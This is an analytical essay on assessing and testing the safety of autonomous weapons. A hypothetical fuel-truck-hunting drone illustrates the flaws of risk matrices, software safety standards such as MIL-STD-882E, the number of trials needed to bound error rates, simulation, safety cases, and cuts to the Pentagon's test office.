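The Patriot's record in Iraq shows how much risk the lowest band allows. Army investigators called the system's 18 per cent rate of engaging friendly aircraft unacceptable, but the risk would be rated low even if an assessor counted the death of an aircrew as major harm.

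### Higher ratings for smaller risks

A 19 per cent chance of major harm is rated low, the same as a one-in-a-million chance, although it is 190,000 times as likely. A 41 per cent chance of moderate harm is rated higher. If, for illustration, major harm counts as 100 and moderate harm as 10, the expected harm is 0.19 × 100 = 19 for the lower-rated risk and 0.41 × 10 = 4.1 for the higher-rated one. The ratings put these two risks in the wrong order whenever major harm is more than about 2.2 times as bad as moderate harm.

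*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that risk matrices can give identical ratings to very different risks, which Cox calls "range compression", and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent.

Decisions based on a risk matrix can be worse than random if the more severe harms are also less frequent. For example, a commander might face major harms with a likelihood of 10 to 20 per cent and a severity of 100, and moderate harms with a likelihood of 40 to 60 per cent and a severity of 10. The expected harm is then at least 10 for each major risk and at most 6 for each moderate one. If the matrix rated the moderate risks higher, a commander who compared one of each and dealt first with the higher-rated one would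 choose wrongly every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. With weapons, the more severe harms are plausibly less frequent because commanders take the most trouble to prevent the worst accidents.

Cox also argues that the ratings are a poor guide to spending. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two improvements to a weapon. The first would cut the chance of major harm from 19 to 1 per cent, which removes 18 units of expected harm but leaves the rating at low. The second would cut the chance of moderate harm from 41 to 39 per cent, which removes only 0.2 units but changes the rating from high to low. A developer who needed a better rating to get the weapon approved would choose the second.

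Scoring severity is difficult too, because nobody knows in advance which truck the drone will hit. Suppose one wrong strike in five kills ten people at a market, which counts as major harm, and the other four each wreck an empty truck, which counts as light harm. One assessor might enter these outcomes separately, as a 9 per cent chance of major harm, rated low, and a 36 per cent chance of light harm, rated negligible. Another assessor with the same information about the same drone might make a single entry for "wrong strike", with a likelihood of 45 per cent and severity based on the worst outcome, and rate the risk high. Cox concludes that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

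### Caveats and refinements

Blanchard and colleagues cite Cox and present their matrix as a starting point. They call its thresholds preliminary and don't try to settle which kind of matrix is best. Faults in particular cells therefore don't refute their wider proposal, and a regulator could correct some of them by changing a few ratings. If major harm in the lowest likelihood band were rated high, for example, the 19 per cent risk would no longer rank below the moderate one. But a one-in-a-million chance of major harm would then also be rated high, so regulators would need narrower bands for small likelihoods as well.

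Practitioners have reasons to keep using matrices despite these faults. According to Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, they keep workshops on track, draw attention to the highest priorities and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. These are good reasons to use a matrix in a workshop, but weaker reasons to base a weapon's approval on its rating.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed bands with fuzzy sets, which allow a value to belong partly to two bands. In a simple version, membership of the second band could rise steadily from zero at a likelihood of 15 per cent to full at 25 per cent. A likelihood of 19 per cent would then belong 0.6 to the first band and 0.4 to the second. If low counts as 1 and high as 2, major harm scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 at 19 per cent and 1.6 at 21 per cent, so the score no longer jumps at 20 per cent.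 But major harm still scores 1 at any likelihood below 15 per cent, so fuzzy sets don't solve the problem of the band's width.

Continuous scales would remove the bands. The assessor plots each risk on a diagram with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other, and can show uncertainty as a range. If the fuel truck drone's error rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 per cent, its risk would appear as a bar from 26 to 70 per cent on the likelihood axis. This would correct the misranking of the 19 and 41 per cent risks, but as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, assessors might still disagree about how bad a consequence is.

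They also mention Bayesian influence diagrams in a footnote. Arrows in these diagrams connect factors that affect each other, and the assessor gives each factor a probability for every state of the factors that influence it. For the drone, one arrow would run from haze to the error rate, and others from the error rate and the traffic to a wrong strike. With no weather forecast, the chance of a wrong strike in the earlier example is 35 per cent. If the forecast puts the chance of haze at 80 per cent, it rises to 0.8 × 70 = 56 per cent. The diagram accounts for the failure of independence, provided somebody has noticed that haze matters.

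*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment with probability distributions. An ordinal scale ranks "serious" above "moderate" but doesn't define by how much, so multiplying either by a probability is meaningless. Replacing the labels with quantities would remove most of the faults Cox describes. But the assessor of a new weapon may have little basis for those quantities, and a detailed distribution built on guesses can look better founded than it is.

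### Raising the rating when evidence is weak

A probability estimate of 10 per cent might come from hundreds of flights over the same roads or from a designer's impression. To distinguish these cases, Blanchard and colleagues adopt a proposal by the risk researcher Terje Aven, in which assessors grade the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak and adjust the probability accordingly.

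The strength-of-knowledge grade depends on whether relevant data exist, whether the assumptions are sound, how well people understand what they are assessing, and whether experts agree. Assessors should also check whether unexpected events remain possible given the evidence. For an autonomous weapon, Blanchard and colleagues suggest using data from simulations, field trials and combat. They also suggest studies of how people perceive the military use of such weapons, but these seem more relevant to what a community will accept than to how often the software makes mistakes.

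In one example, assessors put the likelihood of erroneous targeting in the lowest band, 0 to 20 per cent, but on weak evidence. They put the likelihood of an adversarial attack, in which an enemy deliberately deceives the software, in the next band, 20 to 40 per cent, on strong evidence. Correcting for the weak evidence moves erroneous targeting one column to the right in the matrix, so the two could count as equally large risks.

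Weaker knowledge raises the rating for erroneous targeting from low to high if the harm would be major, and from negligible to high if it would be serious. If the harm would be light, the rating stays at negligible however little the assessors know.

This correction marks an estimate as poorly supported but doesn't measure how poorly. Moving the estimate one column adds roughly 20 percentage points whether it came from three test flights or none, and nothing in the evidence determines that amount. Blanchard and colleagues do not specify how far medium knowledge should move a risk, or what to do with a weakly supported estimate that is already in the highest band. Weak evidence may also mean that an estimate is too high, so always moving it upwards is a precaution rather than a measurement, though it may well be a sensible one for a weapon.

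Assessors can quantify some kinds of ignorance, such as uncertainty about the error rate, by giving a range. Doubt about whether the local trucks look like those in the tests is much harder to quantify, and rating that knowledge as "weak" may be more honest than giving a number.

The grades are also subjective, although Blanchard and colleagues introduce them partly to limit the effects of subjectivity. Two teams may disagree about whether 200 flights in another country amount to medium or weak knowledge, but they could then compare the two countries' roads and trucks. The grades give a developer a reason to run more tests, since stronger evidence can lower the rating even if the estimated probability stays the same.

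Some of this benefit is lost if the assessor merges the strength-of-knowledge grade into the risk rating. Suppose extensive trials of one drone show a 30 per cent chance of major harm, while another drone has only a rough, untested estimate of 10 per cent. If the assessor raises the second rating because the evidence is weak, both risks are rated high. The first drone needs better software or should stay on the ground, whereas the second needs testing. A commander who sees only "high" cannot tell which drone needs which response, so assessors should report the strength of knowledge beside the rating.

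### A standard that avoids estimating software failures

US military engineers have used risk matrices for decades. The current one is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It has four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and four risk levels (low, medium, serious and high).

In its example probability bands, "frequent" means 10 per cent or more, "probable" 1 to 10 per cent, "occasional" 0.1 to 1 per cent, "remote" from one in a million to one in a thousand, and "improbable" anything less. Its severity scale classes any accident that could kill someone as "catastrophic". The Patriot's 18 per cent would therefore be frequent and catastrophic, which gives a risk rating of "high". If the same shoot-downs were counted per coalition flight, at about one in 20,000, they would be remote and catastrophic, which gives a rating of "serious".

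These bands suit rare accidents much better than bands of 20 percentage points. They still group very different risks together, since "remote" covers a thousandfold range and a catastrophe may kill one person or a hundred. The Department of Defense requires programmes to document every numerical definition of probability they use, so an assessor of the fuel truck drone would have to state whether a figure was per truck, per flight or per year.

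For software, however, the Department of Defense does not rely on probability and severity alone. According to the standard, finding the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be done from historical data. An engineer can calculate a failure rate for bearings by running a thousand identical ones until they wear out, but software does not wear out, and a program written for one weapon has no record in any other. An error in the program will cause a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, so the probability of failure is the probability of meeting those conditions.

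According to a presentation at a conference of NDIA, the American defence industry's association, analysts often set the probability of a software failure to 1 in fault trees, which are diagrams that show which failures must combine to cause an accident. If the accident also requires a mechanical safety catch to fail, and the catch fails independently once in 1,000 times, the accident has a probability of one in 1,000. This assumption is cautious for a system with other safeguards, but for a drone with no safeguard after launch, it puts the probability of a wrong strike at 1, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to launch.

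MIL-STD-882E instead grades software by how much control it has. Software is "autonomous" if it controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing can reliably detect an error and intervene in time. Such software is "semi-autonomous" if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. It is "redundant fault tolerant" if a person or another device must complete each command and there are several independent safeguards against each known hazard. "Influential" software only gives operators safety-related information, and software in the last category has no effect on safety.

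The Department of Defense combines this category with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how rigorously developers must check the software. At index 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety tests. They can omit the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analyses at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety tests.

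The fuel truck drone would be at index 1, because it can kill people and nobody can stop it after launch. Adding a data link and a supervisor who could abort the attack might make its software semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1. Even if a person had to approve every strike and the system had further independent safeguards, the index would move only to 2.

If developers do not complete the tasks for index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk, to which a user representative must agree. Like Aven's correction, this rule treats a lack of evidence as a reason for a worse rating, but nobody has to invent a probability first and then adjust it.

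But the index measures how much checking the software needs, not how safe it is. The Department of Defense warns against confusing criticality with risk and notes that a low index number does not make a design unacceptable. A developer could complete every task for the fuel truck drone and still not know how often it would attack a civilian truck.

An appendix gives example criteria for rating the defects that remain after the checks. These criteria also avoid probabilities and rely largely on counting safeguards. The rating is high if a defect could lead directly to a death, or if no independent safeguard remains to prevent one. It is serious if one safeguard remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain.

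This works only if the safeguards function and are independent. Before the Tornado shoot-down, an assessor might have rated a classification error by the Patriot as medium because the friend-or-foe signal and the operator were supposed to prevent an attack, but neither did.

### Checking software that learns

Analysing the code, as index 1 requires, tells an engineer little about an image classifier, whose errors come mainly from its training.

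*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on machine learning. In 2021, the cover letter to a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, had already called the standard "woefully lacking" in this respect and attributed the gap to the old assumption that software is deterministic. But that assumption is not the main difficulty, since an ordinary image classifier is deterministic too.

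The department has revised the standard since 2012, although not mainly to deal with AI. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023, added civilian harm to the text. Under the department's plan for the update, safety reviews of future weapons were to consider features such as a pre-planned way to abort an attack after launch. Hales lists no changes to the risk matrix or the software categories.

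A working group later found 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, expected 882F to follow if the department's standardisation council approved a revision. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the latest version. A rule that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still refers to 882E.

Engineers have been working out equivalent checks for AI. Green describes guidelines by Bruce Nagy, a Navy safety specialist, with 14 tasks that run from writing the requirements to testing. Which tasks developers must do depends on how much confidence they need in the AI's behaviour. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024) in *Workforce Development*, the Pentagon has also developed an introductory course for safety engineers that covers such tasks and a criticality index for AI.

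These checks bring back likelihood, which MIL-STD-882E was designed to do without. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, explains in a presentation that developers of an AI system have to state their expectations as a likelihood of success. For ordinary software, a requirement might be that the weapon never fires outside its geofence, and an engineer can look for the lines of code that enforce it. For a classifier, the requirement would have to be something like "misidentifies no more than 1 per cent of civilian trucks", and an engineer can't tell from reading the code whether the classifier meets it.

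## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

To find out whether a classifier misidentifies at most 1 per cent of civilian trucks, testers have to test it on civilian trucks and count its mistakes. The number of trucks they need depends on the error rate they want to rule out and how sure they want to be.

### The number of trials

If a classifier misidentifies a fraction *F* of civilian trucks and its errors are independent, it identifies *n* trucks in a row correctly with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent error rate, it would identify 100 trucks without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, so such a result is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

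Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need a run long enough that a classifier with the error rate they want to rule out would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a mistake. If *C* is the confidence level, the condition is (1 − *F*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which testers round up to 299.

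| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When *F* is small, ln(1 − *F*) is close to −*F*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so at 95 per cent confidence *n* is about 3/*F*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and often use it in reverse. At the same confidence, *n* trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above roughly 3/*n*. For example, 60 flights without a failure rule out a rate above roughly 5 per cent.

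The 95 per cent is the probability that the test rejects a classifier with an error rate of 1 per cent, not the probability that a classifier that passes is good enough. If a ministry tests 100 designs that all have an error rate just above 1 per cent, about five will pass even though none meets the limit. The test also rejects many good designs. A classifier with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of classifying all 299 trucks correctly. Testers can allow one mistake, but then they need 473 trucks to keep the same 95 per cent confidence.

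These figures are per truck, but a commander is more interested in the risk per flight. If the fuel truck drone sees 60 civilian trucks on each flight, the error rate per truck must be below about 0.017 per cent to keep the chance of a wrong strike under 1 per cent. Showing this would require testing the drone on nearly 18,000 trucks.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Requirements for passenger aircraft are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

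Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

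Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, testers had to run the program almost 12 times as long to make its mean time to failure 3.7 times as long. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

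If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) for an observer with no prior opinion about it. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 100 hours, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see it run for a billion hours without failing. Prior knowledge can help, but an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must practically have believed that before the test.

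The fuel truck drone doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner. A 1 per cent chance of a wrong strike on a 20-minute flight means about three failures in 100 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. Completing 299 test flights without a wrong strike could rule out a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the technology that protects soldiers from the enemy also makes a system more complex.

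But armies may launch such drones in large numbers. At a 1 per cent failure rate, 10,000 flights would lead to about 100 wrong strikes. To show that 10,000 flights would lead to no more than one wrong strike on average, testers would need 29,956 test flights without a failure, about three times as many as the army intends to make. By the rule of three, this ratio is about the same for a fleet of any size.

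Testing the classifier on stored pictures is much faster. At a tenth of a second each, 29,956 pictures take 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work for some slow systems, but point out that someone must also check whether each answer is correct. For a classifier, people must also collect the pictures, and the formula does not apply to every set of 29,956 pictures.

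### The comparison with driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, developers would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

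Estimating a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, developers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

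A contributor to a system-safety mailing list asks in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) why a test fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but a fleet that large would probably already be carrying customers, so the evidence would come from use rather than from testing before release.

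Autonomous weapons are harder to test realistically before deployment than driverless cars. Carmakers can test a car on the streets where it will later drive, with a trained driver ready to take over. Weapons makers can fly a drone over a test range with a dummy warhead, but they cannot test it in the future battles where it will be used.

### What the formula requires

The formula is valid only under four conditions, all of which can fail in war: testers draw the trials at random from the conditions of use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same after testing, and nobody deliberately looks for cases in which it fails.

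Testers would need to know the conditions of use before they could sample from them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, passers-by, friendly forces and enemy actions among the factors that affect an autonomous system, and estimates that they could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Twenty factors with four settings each give about a trillion combinations. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which people use it, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

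Even a representative sample supports a claim only about the average error rate. If one civilian vehicle in 1,000 is a school bus, a random sample of 299 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. The classifier could misclassify every school bus as a military truck, and the overall error rate could still be 0.1 per cent, well below the limit of 1 per cent.

Trials are not independent when testers reuse the same objects. A set of 300 pictures may show only ten trucks, 30 times each. If the classifier always treats pictures of the same truck alike, the pictures amount to only ten trials, which can rule out error rates above 26 per cent but not all those above 1 per cent. A week of flights in the same weather has a similar flaw. According to the guidebook, repeating identical conditions does not show how a system performs in others.

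The evidence also applies only to the version tested. An update can introduce new errors, so an army that updates its drones every month would in principle need another 299 clean trials each time. Engineers also often compress a network to fit a drone's small computer, which may change the classifier's answers even without retraining.

An enemy violates the last condition by seeking out whatever fools the classifier, however rarely it would come up in random trials.

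### Why more trials do not repair an unrepresentative test

Suppose testers have used only types of truck common in their own country, and a share *w* of the civilian trucks in the search area are of other types. Then the overall error rate is

F = (1 − w) × F_known + w × F_new

where F_known is the error rate for the tested types and F_new the rate for the others. If *w* is 10 per cent and the testers have had 299 clean trials, they can put F_known below 1 per cent, but F_new could be anything up to 100 per cent. The overall rate could then be as high as 10.9 per cent. With 29,956 clean trials the upper limit is 10.0 per cent, so a hundred times as much testing has achieved almost nothing.

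Thirty clean trials with the missing types would help far more. They would put F_new below about 9.5 per cent and, together with the original 299 trials, reduce the overall limit to roughly 1.9 per cent.

Testers can do this only if they know which types are missing. If they could survey the roads and found that 299 randomly chosen trucks were all of types they had tested, they could put *w* below 1 per cent. But the roads in this example are behind enemy lines, and the traffic may change before the launch. The testers also don't know what counts as a different type for the classifier. A familiar truck covered in mud may be as new to it as a foreign one. This is distribution shift again, and because of it even a figure from a very large test can depend on conditions the testers know little about.

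### Simulation

In a simulator, testers can fly the drone a million times, including in snowstorms and over crowds. If it never attacks a civilian truck, the rule of three puts its failure rate in the simulated world below 0.0003 per cent. That limit applies to the real world only if the drone behaves the same way there.

Testers can check a simulator by repeating some of its flights for real. The chance of a real failure is at most the chance of a simulated failure plus the chance that simulation and reality disagree. If 300 paired flights show no disagreement, the chance of disagreement is below about 1 per cent. More simulated flights cannot bring the upper limit on the chance of a real failure below about 1 per cent. Reducing that limit to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 real flights, even though the simulator was meant to make so many real flights unnecessary.

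A simulator is still useful for finding errors and for deciding which real flights are worth making. But testers need it most for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage, where they can't compare its results with real flights. They have to assume that if it is accurate in conditions they can test, such as sunshine, it is also accurate in those they can't, such as smoke.

The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy that year, in both cases because the programme had not set aside enough resources to validate its simulations.

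### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random. They might vary the light and the camera angle until the classifier's output changes, or ask a team of specialists to fool it with paint and netting. This finds errors much faster than random trials, and engineers can then correct them or rule out using the weapon in the conditions that cause them.

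Combinatorial testing systematically covers small combinations of conditions, such as every pair. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 possible combinations, but about 15 tests can include every pair of settings at least once. Those tests would reveal a failure that always occurs in haze at dusk, but might miss one that also requires a wet road. The loss of an RAF Tornado to a US Patriot missile in 2003 also required at least three things to go wrong together.

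A deliberate search for failures does not measure how often a system will fail in use. If specialists fool the classifier in 12 of 1,000 attempts, that doesn't mean its error rate on the road is 1.2 per cent, because they chose the cases for their difficulty. If they never fool it, they know only that this team did not succeed in the time it had, and an enemy may have more time.

A stress test can often support a stronger conclusion about a bridge than about software. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will almost certainly carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A classifier that copes with thick fog, for example, may fail in light haze. They therefore regard stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging.

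### Proofs about parts of the system

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a simple classifier calculates its "military truck" score as 2*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels, and the drone attacks if the score is above 0.4. If *a* is between 0.1 and 0.2 and *b* is between 0.3 and 0.4, the score must be between −0.2 and 0.1, so the drone will not attack for any of the infinitely many brightness values in these ranges.

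Engineers can apply the same method to a real network by calculating the range of possible values layer by layer. They can then sometimes prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. But the calculated ranges tend to widen with each layer. In a large network they may become so wide that they include "attack", even if no picture in the set would produce that answer. The proof then fails, and the engineers still don't know whether there is an error.

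The larger difficulty is defining what to prove. A picture of the same truck from the other side differs from the original in nearly every pixel, so a proof about small changes to the original doesn't cover it. Nobody has a formula that defines all pictures of civilian trucks, which engineers would need to prove that the classifier never labels one as a target.

Ordinary code is more suitable for formal proof. Engineers could prove that the drone's software never arms the warhead when its calculated position is outside the geofence, but not that the calculated position is correct. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Proof-checking tools have improved greatly since their 1993 paper, which has reduced the risk of errors in proofs but not the risk of a mismatch.

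### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A drone could be programmed not to attack anything that looks unlike its training data. It would not have to identify a combine harvester, for example, only detect that the picture is unusual. One method compares the network's internal values for a new picture with those for the training pictures, and treats a large difference as a warning. Another trains several networks separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

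Suppose 10 per cent of civilian trucks are unfamiliar and the classifier mistakes 30 per cent of these for military trucks. Unfamiliar trucks then add 3 percentage points to the overall error rate. If a detector caught 95 per cent of them and missed the rest at random, they would add only 0.15 points. But the detector is likely to miss the trucks that most resemble the military trucks in the training data, which are also the ones the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier gets all the missed trucks wrong, they add 0.5 points, which is still a large improvement on 3.

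The 95 per cent figure must come from a test with unfamiliar trucks that somebody chose, and the trucks on the road may be unfamiliar in some other way. Separately trained networks also tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. If three networks have all learned that green means military, they will agree that a civilian truck with a green tarpaulin is military.

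The detector also makes the drone reject some real targets. If an army sees its drones returning without attacking, it may lower the detector's sensitivity, and the earlier test results would then no longer apply.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the fuel truck drone, the overall claim might be that a flight over certain roads in October has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending in a wrong strike. The smaller claims could be that the classifier rarely misidentifies the types of truck it was tested on, that nearly all trucks on those roads are of those types, that the geofence works, and that the drones run the tested software.

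Test results can then support the claim about the classifier, and a proof can support the claim about the geofence, while the claim about the roads needs intelligence reports. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends combining evidence in this way because no single test method provides enough evidence. A safety case also makes gaps easier to see, since a critic can ask where the evidence about the roads came from and how old it is.

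Weak evidence stays weak when it is part of a longer argument. If the overall claim depends on five smaller ones and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They calculate that rigorously combining a good test record with a good development method gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

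A manufacturer might also cite its own record. If its last five products all met their requirements, an observer with no other information should give the next one a (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86 per cent, chance of meeting its own. Even that estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and a drone that chooses its own targets may not be similar to a remotely piloted one.

A safety case for the fuel truck drone could support a claim about particular roads in a particular month. It would be much less convincing if the claim covered wartime use in general, because nobody could show that the surroundings would always match those in the tests.

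### American guidance and its limits

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets detailed rules for testing military AI. It requires a set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no items with the training data. The set must include examples unlike those in training, as well as possible faulty inputs. Test plans must also state when developers retrain the software and how testers will check it afterwards. The manual directly addresses the problem of unrepresentative tests by suggesting that testers measure how closely the test data match the actual surroundings. However, someone still has to know what those surroundings will be.

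The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people, as an image classifier does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, because the procedures for testing them are not mature. The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

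Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. Kuntz traces errors to flaws in the training data, the algorithm, or how users interpret its results. Testing a classifier on stored pictures would not reveal errors of interpretation, so testers also have to observe its users.

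In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Some of the tested weapons differed from those that troops would receive, some simulations were poor, and some test ranges could not provide realistic conditions. The proportions of each rating were similar in the previous nine years, and most of these systems were not autonomous weapons, so the shortcomings are neither new nor specific to AI.

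### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the consequences a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It reported that DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. DOT&E oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. That is about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in early 2026, not counting military staff and contractors.

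Staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but limited how broadly and deeply the office could oversee testing.

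Under the "middle tier" procurement route, programmes can skip some of the usual steps to deliver weapons sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes. Some DOT&E staff now worry that the armed forces could use the route to avoid certain tests.

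War on the Rocks, a defence website, made a related criticism in 2026 of the Pentagon's adoption of general-purpose AI models. In May the department raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluating them. The website also argued that cutting evaluation short to meet a 30-day deployment deadline would be self-defeating, because operators learn to avoid systems they don't trust. These models are generative AI, which the 2024 test manual excludes, but they are not autonomous weapons.

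DOT&E said in March 2026 that it would work with other parts of the Pentagon to overhaul its testing policies and manuals. It said that quantifying the risks of AI-enabled systems would take more expertise in data analysis and software integration. By June it was studying its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

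## Limiting the conditions of use and reassessing in service

A commander who cannot improve a weapon's software or wait for more tests can still decide where, when and against what to use it. If the fuel truck drone misidentifies 1 per cent of civilian trucks and meets 60 of them, the chance of at least one error is about 45 per cent. If it meets only 10, the chance falls to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

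Reducing the number of civilian trucks from 60 to 10 also makes the outcome easier to forecast. The best possible forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Uncertainty about the error rate matters less too. If the error rate per truck could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one error is between 26 and 70 per cent with 60 trucks, but between 5 and 18 per cent with 10. If there are no civilian trucks in the area, the drone cannot mistake one for a target, whatever its error rate.

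The commander now depends less on knowledge of the software and more on information about the area, which may also be wrong. Suppose intelligence officers report that the enemy has closed the roads to civilians, and one such report in five is mistaken. If the usual 60 trucks are on the roads whenever the report is mistaken, the overall chance of an error is 0.2 × 45 per cent, or 9 per cent, about the same as with 10 trucks.

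### Targets, area, time and number of attacks

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published with the ICRC, describes limits on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people interact with it. One limit on the weapon is a narrow target profile. For example, the commander might let the drone attack only trucks that travel in groups of three or more. This would spare a lone milk tanker, but also a lone military truck, and it would not protect three milk tankers travelling together. Planners can also add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, but it protects only the places they have mapped.

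If the 60 civilian trucks are spread evenly over the 25 square kilometres, a square two kilometres on each side contains about 10. The search time also matters, because trucks keep arriving. If another truck enters the small square every two minutes, the drone could meet 20 trucks in 20 minutes, which gives an 18 per cent chance of an error. The drone needs less than six minutes to search the square once if it flies at 90 kilometres an hour with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide. A six-minute limit would keep the number of trucks to about 13 and the chance of an error to 12 per cent.

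Limits on the number of attacks matter most when many weapons have the same flaw. Scharre advises armed forces to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the drones' software mistakes milk tankers for military trucks, in which case every drone would hit a tanker. If the commander launches ten drones at once, the expected number of wrong strikes is one. Launching one, inspecting the result and cancelling the rest after a mistake reduces this to 0.1. Without a data link, nobody can correct a drone in flight, so the commander can respond to a mistake only between launches. But pausing gives the military trucks time to leave.

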